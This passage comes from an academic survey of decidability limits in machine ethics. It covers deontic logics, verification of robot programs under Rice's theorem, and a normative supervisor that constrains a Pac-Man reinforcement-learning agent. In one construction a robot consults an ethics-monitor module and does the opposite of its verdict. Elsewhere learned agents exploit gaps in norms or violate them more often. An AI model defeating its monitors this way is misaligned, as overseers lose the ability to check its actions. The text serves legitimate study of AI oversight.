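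In a logic that is only semidecidable, an exhaustive search will eventually find a proof that an action is permitted if one exists, but no procedure can confirm in every case that there is no proof that the action is prohibited. Bringsjord and colleagues write that we know a formula is unprovable because someone has found a countermodel. This works for Murakami's logic, but it cannot work in general for an undecidable logic with a complete proof search. If a search could find a countermodel for every unprovable formula, running it in parallel with the proof search would decide the logic.

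Undecidability is not a problem if a code settles the status of every action. Suppose that, in every situation the robot can describe, either Pa or Fa follows from the code and the facts. A program that searches for both proofs in parallel will then always find one, even if the logic is only semidecidable. Bringsjord and colleagues expect something like this of a real hospital code, which they say would classify every basic action as permissible, obligatory or forbidden.

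Even a code that covers all cases may not settle whether an action is permitted when the robot lacks information. Suppose a dose is forbidden if the patient has had one in the last four hours and permitted otherwise. If the chart is missing, the robot can derive neither that the dose is permitted nor that it is forbidden. Designers could add a rule that permits whatever the code and the known facts do not forbid. This would settle every action's status, but the robot would have to establish that a prohibition is unprovable before applying the rule, so permissions would no longer be semidecidable.

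### What to do when no answer comes

Suppose the robot's planner proposes an action a, and a sound prover checks it against a consistent code but runs out of time before establishing either Pa or Fa. Designers can choose among four main policies for this case.

| Policy | Error that remains | Which of the 2006 conditions fails |
|---|---|---|
| Act only on proved permission | The robot withholds permissible acts, some of them obligatory | The duty to perform all obligatory actions, and also the ban on impermissible ones if waiting is forbidden |
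| Act unless the prover finds a prohibition | The robot performs forbidden acts whose prohibition the prover missed | The ban on impermissible actions |
| Follow a default after a time limit | One of these two errors, depending on the default for that kind of action | The ban on impermissible actions if the default is to act, the duty to perform obligatory ones if it is to refrain |
| Ask a human | The robot may wait too long, and the human may be wrong | The duty to perform obligatory actions if the answer is late, either condition if it is wrong |

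Under the 2006 paper's policy, the robot acts only when it can prove that the action is permissible. As the case of the late pain medication showed, this keeps the robot from doing anything forbidden only where waiting is permissible. If the robot must also prove that waiting is permissible, it may be left without any approved course. The formula Pa ∨ P¬a is a theorem of SDL, so either acting or refraining is always permissible, but neither Pa nor P¬a is a theorem by itself. The robot may therefore be able to prove that at least one of the two is permissible but not which one, even though it must either act or refrain.

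Bringsjord's own RAIR Lab regards such paralysis as a mistake. In its example, a robot that ought to help all injured soldiers finds two but has only one health pack. The robot should not freeze and help neither. Here the cause of freezing would be a conflict between duties rather than a missing proof, but the soldiers would go without help in either case.

Some robots carry out whatever act their planner proposes unless their prover finds a prohibition. If the ethical code is consistent, such a robot never withholds an obligatory act that its planner proposes, because the code does not forbid what it requires. Duties for which the planner proposes no act still go unfulfilled. The policy also needs a time limit, because otherwise the prover may search forever for a prohibition that does not exist, and the robot will never act.

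Setting a default for each kind of action lets designers choose which errors to risk. If the prover has no answer after a second, a robot might give routine pain medication but leave life support on. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe a version that guarantees an approved output. A judge program checks each output of an AI system and replaces any it rejects with a fallback it is known to approve. This works if the AI system and the judge always halt and every situation has an approved fallback. If permissibility under the code is undecidable, however, a judge that always halts cannot match it exactly. A judge that never approves an impermissible action will therefore reject some permissible ones, and on a hospital ward there may be no fallback that is safe for every patient.

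Designers might try to make the default permissible by adding a rule to the robot's ethical code, such as "if the prover has found nothing within a second, the routine dose is permitted". This rule would make the code contradictory if the code already forbids the dose by a proof that the prover missed. To avoid the contradiction, the designers would have to weaken the prohibition so that it lapses whenever the prover is slow. The robot would then comply with its code, but only because the designers had changed the code to fit the prover's limits.

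One might still hope to choose the defaults so well that the robot never does anything forbidden and never omits anything obligatory, whatever it does in the cases that the code leaves open. For quantified SDL, no program can achieve this under every consistent code. Suppose a program called the governor always halts with the verdict "do a" or "refrain from a". One can then construct a machine M that works as follows:

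1. M writes down a code that describes M's own run, as the formula Run did earlier. (A standard technique lets a program contain its own description.) The code has two norms: if M halts in its green state, a is obligatory, and if M halts in its red state, a is forbidden.
2. M runs the governor on this code.
3. If the governor's verdict is "do a", M halts in the red state. If the verdict is "refrain from a", M halts in the green state.

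If the verdict is "do a", M halts in the red state, so the code implies that a is forbidden. If the verdict is "refrain from a", the code implies that a is obligatory. The verdict is wrong in both cases. The code is still consistent, because M halts in only one of the two states. No hospital would adopt such a code, but it shows that the two conditions of 2006 cannot both hold for every code the language can express, whatever defaults the designers set.

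### Asking a human

Consulting a human differs from the other policies because the answer comes from outside the program. Using their interactive system, the overseers may succeed where the robot failed, perhaps by noticing a useful intermediate step. They may also have the authority to add to the code. If the code leaves an action's status open, they can settle it without contradicting the code, but if a proof that nobody has found already settles it, their decision may contradict the code.

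Some readers will object to the whole argument because humans may have the same limits as machines. Englert and colleagues explicitly make no claim about what a human could decide. If a program could in principle reproduce the overseers' reasoning, the argument with numbered premises applies to the robot and its overseers together. If no program could, the overseers might still get some answers wrong, as nurses and doctors plainly do. The limit therefore gives no reason to think that a robot would do worse than a nurse. But the 2006 paper argued for logic on the ground that proof offers a guarantee that testing cannot, and comparing robots with fallible people does not restore that guarantee.

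Englert and colleagues also worry that people might misuse such results. A government whose autonomous weapon had killed unlawfully could call the malfunction unfortunate but provably unavoidable. Consequences such as the one about missed theorems don't support this excuse. Every sound procedure misses some theorems, but for any particular theorem there is a sound procedure that recognises it, so the mathematics never shows that a given failure was unavoidable.

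### A correct table for finitely many queries

A robot has one code and will face only finitely many queries in its working life. For any finite set of queries, a table of correct answers exists, and a program that reads from this table is sound and complete and always halts on those queries. The undecidability of the logic does not prevent this, because it concerns the infinite set of all queries.

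This objection is correct, but it gives designers no way to obtain the table. If a general method could produce, for any n, the correct table for queries of up to n symbols, designers could decide any query by measuring its length, producing the table and looking up the answer. Deciding every query is impossible, so no such method exists. Fixing the code does not help if the queries remain unlimited, because even with an empty code, deciding what follows means deciding which formulas are valid.

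Size is a further obstacle. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, the number of possible 1,000-symbol strings has about 1,700 digits. Only a tiny share of these will ever come up, but the designers do not know which. They can still prepare a table of answers to the queries they expect. The table is reliable for the queries it covers, and the policies for unanswered queries apply to all others.

### Switching between logics

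A robot might also change its logic to suit the problem. *Piagetian Roboethics via Category Theory* (2011), a chapter extending Bringsjord's programme, proposes robots that reason about logical systems as well as within them. The psychologist Jean Piaget held that sophisticated human thinking goes beyond abstract operations within one logical system, and Bringsjord, a self-described Piagetian, sees mappings between systems as central to human ethical decisions. The chapter uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings that preserve them, to describe such mappings in a form "suitable for mechanization". It presents this as an approach rather than as finished results.

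Switching between logics can make a robot faster, for example by sending a query about one patient's dose to a propositional prover and a query about all patients to a first-order prover. But if a program chooses the logic, that program and all the provers together form a single procedure, so the numbered argument still applies. No computable translation from an undecidable logic into a decidable one can halt on every query and always preserve the correct answer, because the robot could then decide the undecidable logic by translating each query and solving the result.

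The robot might instead change the standard itself, so that what counts as permissible depends on the logic it has chosen. Each answer could then be correct by the standard in force at the time. But the 2006 proposal requires humans to select the logic so that they know which norms the robot will follow. A robot that may choose its own logic needs a further rule for choosing, and its overseers must be able to check that it follows this rule. If the rule is expressive enough, which logic it selects may again be undecidable. The argument would not apply to a switch that no algorithm could carry out, but nobody could program such a switch.

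### Verifying the robot's program

The limits so far concern what follows from a code, while other results concern what a robot's program will do. The best known is Rice's theorem of 1953, which covers properties of what programs compute, such as "never outputs a dose above the maximum". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has the property. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) concludes from this that automated code review and the verification of "aligned" AI behaviour can never give total guarantees, but that is true only of tools that must accept arbitrary programs.

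The limits on deciding what an ethical code implies are independent of the limits on verifying programs. If a robot's ethical code is propositional, its consequences are decidable, but Rice's theorem still rules out a tool that could check every possible controller for that robot. A robot that reasons in an undecidable logic can still have a verified controller. For example, engineers can write a controller that moves the robot's arm only after a proof checker has accepted a proof of permissibility, and they can prove that it works this way, but the robot will fail to find some of the proofs it needs.

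Englert and colleagues describe a moral dilemma in which all the information is available and exactly one choice is right, but no algorithm always finds it. The dilemma is the last of their four versions of the trolley problem, in which someone has to choose where to direct a runaway trolley. In the earlier versions, every option is bad, or the agent cannot foresee what another person will do, or the agent lacks information. In the last version, a repentant villain has written the software for a railway switch and hands over the source code. A robot has to release her if the software is harmless, and keep her in custody if some input would make it send a train onto a track where people are working.

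The problem remains even if the software is known to finish quickly on every input. For any program B, we can write switch software that, given an input of n symbols, simulates the first n steps of B and misdirects the train if B halts within those steps. This software always finishes in time roughly proportional to n, but it is harmful for some input exactly when B halts. A robot that could always identify harmful software could therefore solve the halting problem.

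The moral rule in this case is clear, and the difficulty is establishing a fact about the software. The robot can eventually identify harmful software by trying one input after another, but it cannot always confirm that harmless software is harmless. The case illustrates two of the policies for unanswered queries. If the robot detains the engineer until it has proved her innocent, it may hold an innocent person forever, but if it releases her unless it has proved her guilty, it will sometimes release someone whose software kills. Englert and colleagues admit that their situation is artificial and that such cases may be rare. They add that it is hard even to define a typical instance of the halting problem.

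van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, a report from Utrecht University, ask whether an observer can tell that a robot will always obey given rules. Rice's theorem does not apply directly, because their robots don't compute one output and stop. They sense, plan and act in endless cycles. The report therefore constructs a robot that carries out 100 steps of some Turing machine's computation in each cycle. It obeys the rules until the computation ends, and then switches to actions that break them. The robot always obeys exactly when the computation never ends, so no algorithm can identify all obedient robots. This proof assumes that robots have unlimited memory.

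A further theorem in the report covers robots with limited memory. An observer has a module meant to determine, from the programs and current data of two robots, whether the message that one is about to send the other is ethical. Suppose telling the second robot to go left is ethical and telling it to go right is unethical. The first robot can consult the module about the message that a robot with its own program would send in this situation. If the module returns "ethical", the robot sends "go right", and if it returns "unethical", the robot sends "go left", so the module is wrong in both cases. The proof does not assume that the module is an algorithm, so it applies to any device that the robots can consult.

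The theorem does not cover a device that only the observer can use, or one that can answer "I don't know" instead of yes or no. It also assumes that the module has to predict the message from the robot's program. A monitor that read the finished message before it went out would classify it correctly, because in this model "go right" is unethical whoever sends it. The theorem is therefore compatible with a filter on the robot's outputs like the one that Melo and colleagues describe. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest limiting the programs that robots may run, or choosing rules that avoid the kind of open choice on which the proof depends.

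Researchers disagree about how much of ethics Rice's theorem covers. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* concludes that the theorem does not in general rule out deciding whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being moral or contained. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) holds that the theorem does apply to alignment, because safety concerns what a system does rather than its source code. But the theorem covers only properties that depend on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, over an unlimited range of inputs. Some safety properties also depend on speed, as when a robot has to deliver a drug in time. Whether a Turing machine always answers within 100 steps is decidable, because it can read at most 100 symbols in that time, so only finitely many inputs need checking.

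Real computers have finite memory, so all questions about their behaviour are decidable in principle, but Melo and colleagues reply that this is of little use to engineers. A computer with one megabit of memory has about 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states, and checking them all would take a much larger computer, whose own behaviour would then need checking. They recommend building systems from parts that engineers have already proved safe, using only combinations that preserve safety. They warn that a loop can destroy this guarantee. A neural network always finishes its calculation, but an agent that calls it repeatedly may never stop unless its designers add a counter that forces it to.

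Englert and colleagues likewise want manufacturers to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that the software meets the specification. The authorities would then only have to check the proof, which a computer can do. Such a proof would not cover errors of perception. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* points out that these errors could mislead even a perfect ethical reasoner.

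## Restricted languages and finite models

Designers can have a prover that is sound and complete and always halts if they give up enough expressive power, but the remaining language must still state the norms that matter. Researchers at TU Wien have worked with two propositional logics of this kind and have run one inside a learning agent. Designers can also keep quantifiers but restrict them to a fixed list of individuals.

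### Lightweight deontic logic

Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, start from a logic by Brian Chellas that is weaker than SDL. In Chellas's logic, an action can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction, and two separate duties do not imply a duty to do both things. Engesser and Ciabattoni keep only the formulas in which O and F stand directly in front of a sentence letter or another such norm. Om and FOm are well formed, but O(m ∧ r) and O(m → r) are not. In this fragment no norm implies a different norm, so a program can treat Om as another sentence letter, unrelated to m, and apply ordinary propositional reasoning.

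They then add conditional norms, which the designer writes explicitly as O(q | p) or F(q | p). The condition p can be any formula, but q has to be a letter or a norm. For example, O(F*smoking* | F*drinking*) means that smoking ought to be forbidden if drinking is. Two axioms bring such norms into effect:

- O(q | p) ∧ p → Oq
- F(q | p) ∧ p → Fq

The result is lightweight deontic logic. To test whether a formula is satisfiable, a program adds the matching axiom for each conditional norm the formula contains, then passes the formula and these axioms to a SAT solver. Satisfiability is therefore NP-complete and validity is coNP-complete, as in propositional logic.

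The logic handles Chisholm's surgeon well. The premises Os, O(t | s), F(t | ¬s) and ¬s yield Os and Ft, so he ought to operate and is forbidden to announce that he will. The logic also avoids the trouble Åqvist's systems have with irrelevant facts, because a patient's pain triggers the duty to medicate her whether or not the corridor lamp is on. It does not settle conflicts. In the borrowed weapon example that Piazza and Sabatini take from Plato, it yields both a duty to return the weapon and a prohibition on returning it.

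Several kinds of norm do not fit the language, though designers can often find a substitute.

| Norm | What the language lacks | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Ann or Ben ought to stay | "or" inside O | a new letter for "Ann or Ben stays", defined by an extra premise |
| It is forbidden to give both drugs | "and" inside F | each drug is forbidden if the patient gets the other |
| The robot ought to know when the pump is leaking | belief inside O | the robot ought to check the pump every hour |
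| R2 ought to bring the dose | an agent attached to O | a letter for "R2 brings the dose" |
| Every patient in pain ought to get relief | quantifiers | one norm for each patient |

The ban on "or" inside O is partly deliberate. In SDL, a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it, which is known as Ross's paradox. Lightweight deontic logic blocks this inference, but it also blocks useful ones. The night ward's O(m → r) has to be rewritten as O(r | m), which requires a record once the patient has had her medication, or O(r | Om), which requires one as soon as the medication is obligatory.

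The logic fits the 2006 proposal badly in one respect. If "permitted" means "not forbidden", conditional norms and plain facts can never prove that an action is permitted. A model in which everything is both obligatory and forbidden satisfies all such norms and facts, so ¬Fa ("a is not forbidden") does not follow from them. Designers would have to state each permission themselves.

### Choosing the least violation

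Engesser and Ciabattoni give every norm a weight and have the robot look for the decision that violates the least total weight, rather than prove that a decision is permissible. In their example, an emergency vehicle is coming up behind an autonomous car (e), and there may be a cyclist to the car's right (c). The car can move right to make way (r) or stay in its lane. The norm O(r | e) has weight 1 and F(r | c) has weight 2.

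| | Cyclist present | No cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Car moves right | 2 | 0 |
| Car stays | 1 | 1 |

If the car has no belief about the cyclist, Engesser and Ciabattoni have it compare the worst case of each action. Moving right could bring a penalty of 2 and staying brings a penalty of 1, so the car stays. If the road is clear, staying is the wrong choice by the car's own norms, because moving right would have violated none of them.

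The mismatch disappears if the norms concern the car's beliefs. One norm requires the car to move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist. Another forbids it to move right if it cannot rule out a cyclist. Each norm has weight 1. A car that is unsure whether there is a cyclist violates the prohibition if it moves right, but violates no norm if it stays where it is.

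Finding the best decision then reduces in polynomial time to weighted partial MaxSAT. This is a version of propositional satisfiability with some clauses that must hold and others that carry a penalty when they fail, and the solver minimises the total penalty. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the reduction works under two conditions:

- *Decision-soundness*: at least one decision is available, and every available decision is consistent with the facts, the beliefs and the norms.
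- *Locality*: every norm's condition concerns only the agent's own beliefs. The agent also controls, or has a definite belief about, whether each norm is in force and whether the thing it requires or forbids is the case.

The translation introduces a letter z for each norm, a clause that makes z true exactly when the decision violates the norm, and a penalty equal to the norm's weight when z is true. For the uncertain car, the first norm's condition is false, so its z is false. The second norm's z is equivalent to r, so making r false incurs no penalty, and the car stays.

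These conditions make the decision optimal relative to the agent's beliefs. If its beliefs about the fixed facts are also correct, which Engesser and Ciabattoni call truthfulness, the decision is optimal relative to the actual situation too. But this doesn't guarantee that the car makes way when it should. The uncertain car counts as truthful because it has no false belief about the cyclist, and under the new norms it is right to stay, even though the ambulance still waits behind it on a clear road. The two standards agree here because the designers changed the norms.

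Much of the moral judgement also lies in the choice of weights. Violations add up, so three breaches of weight 1 outweigh one of weight 2. In a code with 100 minor norms of weight 1, a grave norm needs a weight of at least 101 to always prevail. Some comparisons are correct whatever the weights. For example, a surgeon who neither operates nor announces an operation violates one norm, while one who announces it without operating violates that norm and another, which is always worse.

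MaxSAT is NP-hard, so a polynomial translation does not guarantee a quick answer. Engesser and Ciabattoni plan to implement the translation and test how it scales. They also conjecture that satisfiability in the logic with belief operators for several agents is PSPACE-complete.

### Rules with exceptions

Defeasible deontic logic resolves conflicts by priorities instead of weights. Guido Governatori and colleagues set out the version used here in 2013. A theory consists of facts, rules and a priority ordering on the rules. Each fact is a letter or a negated letter, and in simple cases each rule leads from a list of these to another. There are three kinds of rule:

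- A strict rule has no exceptions.
- A defeasible rule holds unless something speaks against it.
- A defeater can block a conclusion but cannot establish one.

Some rules impose duties, while others state what counts as what. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) illustrates why a code needs both. When a norm prohibits violating patient privacy, a robot that opens a certain file breaks the norm only if opening that file counts as violating privacy, which a further rule must specify.

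Suppose a ward's code has these rules for pain medication:

1. If the patient is in pain, the robot ought to give a dose (defeasible).
2. If she has had a dose in the last four hours, the robot ought not to give one (defeasible, with priority over rule 1).
3. If she refuses the dose, this blocks the duty to give it (defeater).

To prove a duty, a program looks for an applicable rule that supports it, then checks that every rule supporting the opposite either does not apply or loses to a stronger rule. If the patient is in pain and had a dose two hours ago, rule 1 supports giving the dose and rule 2 supports withholding it. Rule 2 has priority, so giving the dose is forbidden. If she is in pain, has had no recent dose and refuses, rule 1 supports a duty to give the dose, but rule 3 blocks it. Rule 3 creates no duty of its own, so the robot has no duty either way.

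A program can draw all the conclusions in time proportional to the size of the theory (the number of rules plus the number of letter occurrences). It can keep a count of each rule's unmet conditions and lower the count whenever it derives one of them, so it never has to reason by cases. The logic therefore avoids the coNP-hardness of logics that contain all of propositional logic. But no fact may contain an "or", so a robot that knows only that a patient has a fever or severe pain would not call the doctor, as in the input/output logics without reasoning by cases.

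Designers also need to take care with missing information. If the patient's chart is lost, the theory contains no fact about a recent dose, so Rule 2 does not apply and the program concludes that the robot ought to give the dose. In SDL, by contrast, a code with the exception written into the norm's condition would leave the question open. The designers can add a rule that forbids the dose when the chart is missing, but only if they anticipate the case.

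### A supervisor for a learning agent

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, used this logic to supervise a program that had learned to play the arcade game Pac-Man. The player steers a figure through a maze to collect food pellets while avoiding two ghosts. After Pac-Man eats a "power pellet", the ghosts become scared, and he can eat them for extra points. The program had learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that bring high rewards. Neufeld and colleagues then imposed a norm that the program had not learned, that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.

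Before each move, the supervisor translates the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into facts and runs the theorem prover SPINdle. If a scared ghost is within reach to the north, moving north counts as eating it. The code forbids eating ghosts, so the prover derives that moving north is forbidden. The supervisor removes forbidden moves, and the learned program picks the remaining move with the highest expected score.

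If every move is forbidden, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. For each move, it assumes that the move is obligatory and counts how many rules the prover then applies and how many it defeats. It then chooses the move with the largest difference between the two counts.

In 1,000 games for each set of rules, Neufeld and colleagues obtained these results with an agent that had learned to hunt scared ghosts:

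| Norms in force | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| No eating ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Also no entering a cell with a power pellet | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Also no entering the region around a power pellet | 0% | −175 | 0 |

Enforcing the first norm hardly changed how often Pac-Man won. The theories rarely exceeded 50 rules, and on an ordinary laptop the prover took 1.1 milliseconds per query on average and 97 at most. Finding the lesser evil took 45.6 milliseconds on average and 114 at most. A robot with a tenth of a second to decide would have met its deadline in every ordinary case but could have missed it when every option was bad. This fits the earlier worry that slow answers may cluster in emergencies.

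The stricter norms show the drawback of approximating a code by forbidding more than it does. Neufeld and colleagues wanted to keep Pac-Man out of positions where he might be forced to eat a ghost. When the norms forbade the pellet cells, he could still win in principle, but ghosts could trap him in more places. He also got stuck, because the learned program kept giving its highest rank to a direction that the supervisor had blocked, and the next-ranked action was sometimes to stand still. When the norms forbade whole regions, he could not reach all the food, so he lost every game.

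As Neufeld observes in the 2024 paper, an agent with such a supervisor cannot take the norms into account when it plans, so it does not learn to avoid situations where every move violates one. Learning can even work against the norm. In another of the 2022 experiments, a first violation lifted the prohibition for the rest of the game. Under this rule, Pac-Man broke the norm 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts, compared with about 43 ghosts under the plain prohibition. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra rewards led the learning program into more positions where eating a ghost was unavoidable.

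### Listing the instances of a rule

Lightweight and defeasible deontic logic have no quantifiers, but for a known list of individuals a designer can replace "for all" with a long "and", and "there is" with a long "or". On a ward with 30 beds, "every patient in pain ought to get relief" becomes 30 conditional norms, one for each bed. Because these norms refer to beds instead of names, they also cover patients who have not yet arrived, as long as every patient has a bed. "It ought to be that some nurse or other stays" is harder to express, because it puts an "or" inside the obligation operator O.

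A rule with k variables has nᵏ instances over n individuals. For example, the norm that if x promises y to look after z, then x ought to look after z has three variables, so it has 27,000 instances among 30 people and a billion among 1,000. SPINdle would take around six hours to process a billion rules if its running time grew in proportion to the number of rules from its average on the Pac-Man theories, which have about 50 rules each.

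At any moment, most of these instances do not matter. If people on the ward have made only two such promises, only two instances have true conditions, and a program can generate just those. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report that it was faster to generate the rules about what counts as what anew for each position than to list them all in advance. But this shortcut requires a complete list of facts. If R2 knows only that somebody promised to look after a patient, it cannot tell which instances it can leave out.

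The method is hard to apply to quantifiers over states of affairs. Asimov's First Law, as Bringsjord and colleagues formalise it, applies to every state of affairs that would injure a human. With five sentence letters, a truth table has 2⁵ = 32 rows, and each set of rows corresponds to a different state of affairs. A full list therefore has 2³² entries, or about 4.3 billion. A sixth letter raises the number to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion, whereas a sixth patient adds only one individual.

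Designers can instead write a list of harms and let p range over that list. With ten robots, 50 people and 100 harms, the law has 50,000 instances, which is manageable. The robot has a duty to prevent only the harms on the list. Harms that result from combinations of actions, like the two doses of sedative, are especially easy to miss, since 100 possible actions form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

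### Checking one model

Even with a finite list of individuals, inference has to cover every possible combination of facts. A relation between two people, such as "x has promised to help y", can hold or fail for each of the million ordered pairs among 1,000 people, so there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible patterns of promises. A SAT solver avoids examining them one by one, but it isn't guaranteed to finish quickly. A model checker works with a single pattern that somebody has already specified. It needs at most a billion checks to evaluate the three-variable norm about looking after people, which a fast machine can do in seconds.

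*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses model checking at design time. It gives one algorithm to check whether a learning agent has the right strategic obligations, and another to change the agent's decision policy so that the agent meets them. Because the check runs before the agent acts, it can take longer than would be practical during operation.

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel also judge behaviour in a specified situation. In their 2020 analysis, the program is given a starting situation, a set of actions with stated effects, the values of actions and outcomes, and a plan. It must decide whether the plan is permissible under a given ethical principle. It doesn't need to infer unknown facts, because it can compute the plan's result by carrying out the steps in order. The difficulty of the decision still varies greatly with the principle.

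| Principle | What makes a plan permissible | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | no action in it is bad in itself | linear time |
| Do no harm | no harm in its outcome would have been avoided by leaving out some of its steps | coNP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | no other plan leads to a better outcome | PSPACE-complete |

To apply the principle against doing harm, a program must compare a plan with shortened versions of it. Suppose a robot gives a patient three doses of a drug, and any two of them would kill her. Leaving out one dose would not save her, but leaving out two would, so the plan does harm. The program therefore has to consider sets of steps as well as single steps, and a plan with 30 steps has about a billion such sets. A set whose omission prevents the harm is a short certificate that the plan is impermissible, so deciding whether a plan is permissible under this principle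 is in coNP.

Under utilitarianism, to prove that a robot may stay where it is, a program must show that no sequence of actions would lead to a better result, which is as hard as planning. A description with 30 yes-or-no facts can have a billion possible situations, and the shortest route to the best one may pass through a large share of them. If the principle applied only to plans up to a modest fixed length, a better plan would be a short certificate that staying is impermissible, and the problem would be in coNP.

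Model checking therefore takes little computation when someone has written out the whole model, as in the night ward example with three worlds. It can take a lot when the input is a compact description from which a huge number of situations can arise.

### Complete answers to the wrong question

A complete prover derives everything its formulas imply, but the formulas may not express what the designers meant. Doyle and Patil objected that restricted languages cannot define many concepts people need, and a restricted deontic logic may likewise force designers to omit a norm or replace it with something simpler. The prover then answers questions about the simplified norms, and its output does not reveal the change, whereas a timeout at least shows that a question is still open.

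In an early trial, the blue ghost was the only one Pac-Man was forbidden to eat, yet he ate it without violating the norm. He and the ghost had moved into a power pellet's cell at the same moment. When the prover checked the move, the ghost was not yet scared, so moving there did not count as eating it. A faster or more complete prover would have reached the same result. Neufeld and colleagues compare the case to an agent that acts unethically because it cannot recognise that the act is unethical.

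Designers can choose whether a simpler code errs by being too strict or too permissive, much as they can choose a default for unanswered queries. A stricter code may make the robot withhold a dose it ought to give, while a more permissive one may allow a dose it ought to withhold. If the full code makes distinctions that the simpler language cannot express, no version of the simpler code meets both conditions of the 2006 proposal.

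Defenders of restricted languages can reply that designers may do the expressive reasoning beforehand, as Hooker and Kim do when they test a rule before giving it to a machine. In the Pac-Man experiments, for example, Neufeld and colleagues examined records of violations and then proved that the norm against eating ghosts leaves Pac-Man without a permissible move in only two kinds of position: between two ghosts in a passage or corner, and in a dead end with a ghost at the exit. The proof covers all positions in the game, and the supervisor's logic cannot express its result. But the designers could turn such findings into simple rules against entering particular cells, which the supervisor can apply in milliseconds.

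Designers can also move the prover's work to an earlier stage. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, runs the supervisor during training to determine when to punish the agent for a violation. The 2024 paper constructs a "normative filter", a function that replaces the prover so that the program does not have to call the prover at every step. This greatly reduces training time. Reasoning done before deployment could in principle use a more expressive and slower logic than the robot could use on the ward.

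How well this reply works depends on how much the designers can foresee. Pac-Man's maze has 220 cells, so he and the two ghosts can be arranged in at most about 43 million ways, even if scared ghosts are counted separately. A computer could prepare a verdict for each. A ward described by 100 independent yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ possible situations, too many to judge one by one. General rules can cover many of them at once, but Neufeld and colleagues concede that designers may not always find workable rules that keep an agent out of situations where it has to violate a norm.

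Codes also change, and a supervisor can load a new rule immediately, whereas an agent that learned its norms in training may have to be retrained. An article on the AI research website AIhub describes this drawback of "normative restraining bolts", an earlier method that penalises violations during training.

Some situations will also require distinctions that the designers left out because they did not expect them to matter. The robot could ask for help if it recognised such a situation, but to do so it needs a formula that describes what is unusual about the situation. If R2's language cannot express that one of two visitors disconnected the drip, R2 cannot have a rule for that case, not even a rule to call a nurse.

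## Proof search under a time limit

Designers can instead keep quantifiers, belief and time in the robot's logic, search for each proof until a deadline, and accept that some queries get no answer. R2 could then have a rule for the case where one of two visitors disconnected the drip. If the prover is sound, any proof it finds in time is as trustworthy as one from a complete procedure. The undecidability theorems don't show how often a prover finds proofs in time, so designers have to measure this by experiment.

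### The deontic cognitive event calculus

Bringsjord's laboratory has developed a logic for this purpose, the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC). *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord 2017) describes it as first-order logic with sorts and modalities. A sort is a kind of individual, like a type in a programming language. The sorts include agents, moments, events, types of action (such as eating), actions by particular agents, and fluents. A fluent is a condition that can hold at some moments and not others, such as a pump leaking. The core of DCEC is the event calculus, an older first-order theory of change. In the event calculus, Holds(f, t) means that fluent f holds at moment t, and other formulas state which events start or end which fluents.

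Designers need to quantify over states of affairs to express Asimov's First Law. They can do this in first-order logic because fluents are individuals. The variable then ranges over the fluents in the domain, not over all sets of possible worlds.

Each modality has a place for an agent and a moment. K(a, t, φ) means that a knows φ at t, and B(a, t, φ) that a believes it. There are similar operators for perception, desire, intention, communication and common knowledge. O(a, t, φ, χ) means that at t, given φ, a ought to ensure χ. One rule leads from duties to intentions. Let *pain* stand for "H2 is in pain at nine" and *dose* for "R2 gives H2 her dose at nine":

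- B(R2, 9, *pain*)
- B(R2, 9, O(R2, 9, *pain*, *dose*))
- O(R2, 9, *pain*, *dose*)
- Therefore I(R2, 9, *dose*): R2 intends to give the dose.

The third premise requires that the agent actually have the duty as well as believe it does. Like the 2006 premise about stringent obligations, the rule assumes some obedience, because an agent that correctly believes it has a duty always intends to fulfil it.

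Under another rule, if an agent believes some formulas at one moment, it believes anything provable from them, both at that moment and at every later one. This causes trouble when a belief turns out to be false. Suppose R2 believes at nine that H2 had no dose at eight, and at ten reads on her chart that she did. The rule carries the first belief forward, so at ten R2 believes both. Every formula is provable from a contradiction, so R2 now believes every formula. It therefore meets the belief premises for every conditional duty in its code and, for example, intends to give an antidote to a patient who has not been poisoned. Designers need some way for the robot to give up beliefs, which the rule as stated in 2017 does not provide.

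DCEC defines its operators by rules of inference instead of possible worlds, so a code's consequences are by definition whatever the rules can prove. The earlier result that a logic with perfect recall and common knowledge has no complete proof system therefore doesn't apply, but the rules capture less than full common knowledge. From common knowledge of p, they can derive statements such as "R1 knows that R2 knows that p" to any depth, but they can't derive common knowledge of p from all such statements together.

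### How ShadowProver searches

Programmers have spent decades improving first-order provers, so a prover for DCEC should use one. The fastest way is to treat K as an ordinary predicate, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord show that this can produce contradictions. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and an agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but does not know that Moe is the killer. A first-order prover may replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" anywhere, including inside K. It then derives that the agent knows that Moe is the killer, which contradicts the assumption that the agent does not know this.

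ShadowProver, the laboratory's prover for DCEC, hides the modal formulas from the first-order prover:

1. It replaces every formula that begins with a modality by a sentence letter, the formula's "shadow".
2. It passes the result to SNARK, an ordinary first-order prover. If SNARK proves the goal, the search is over.
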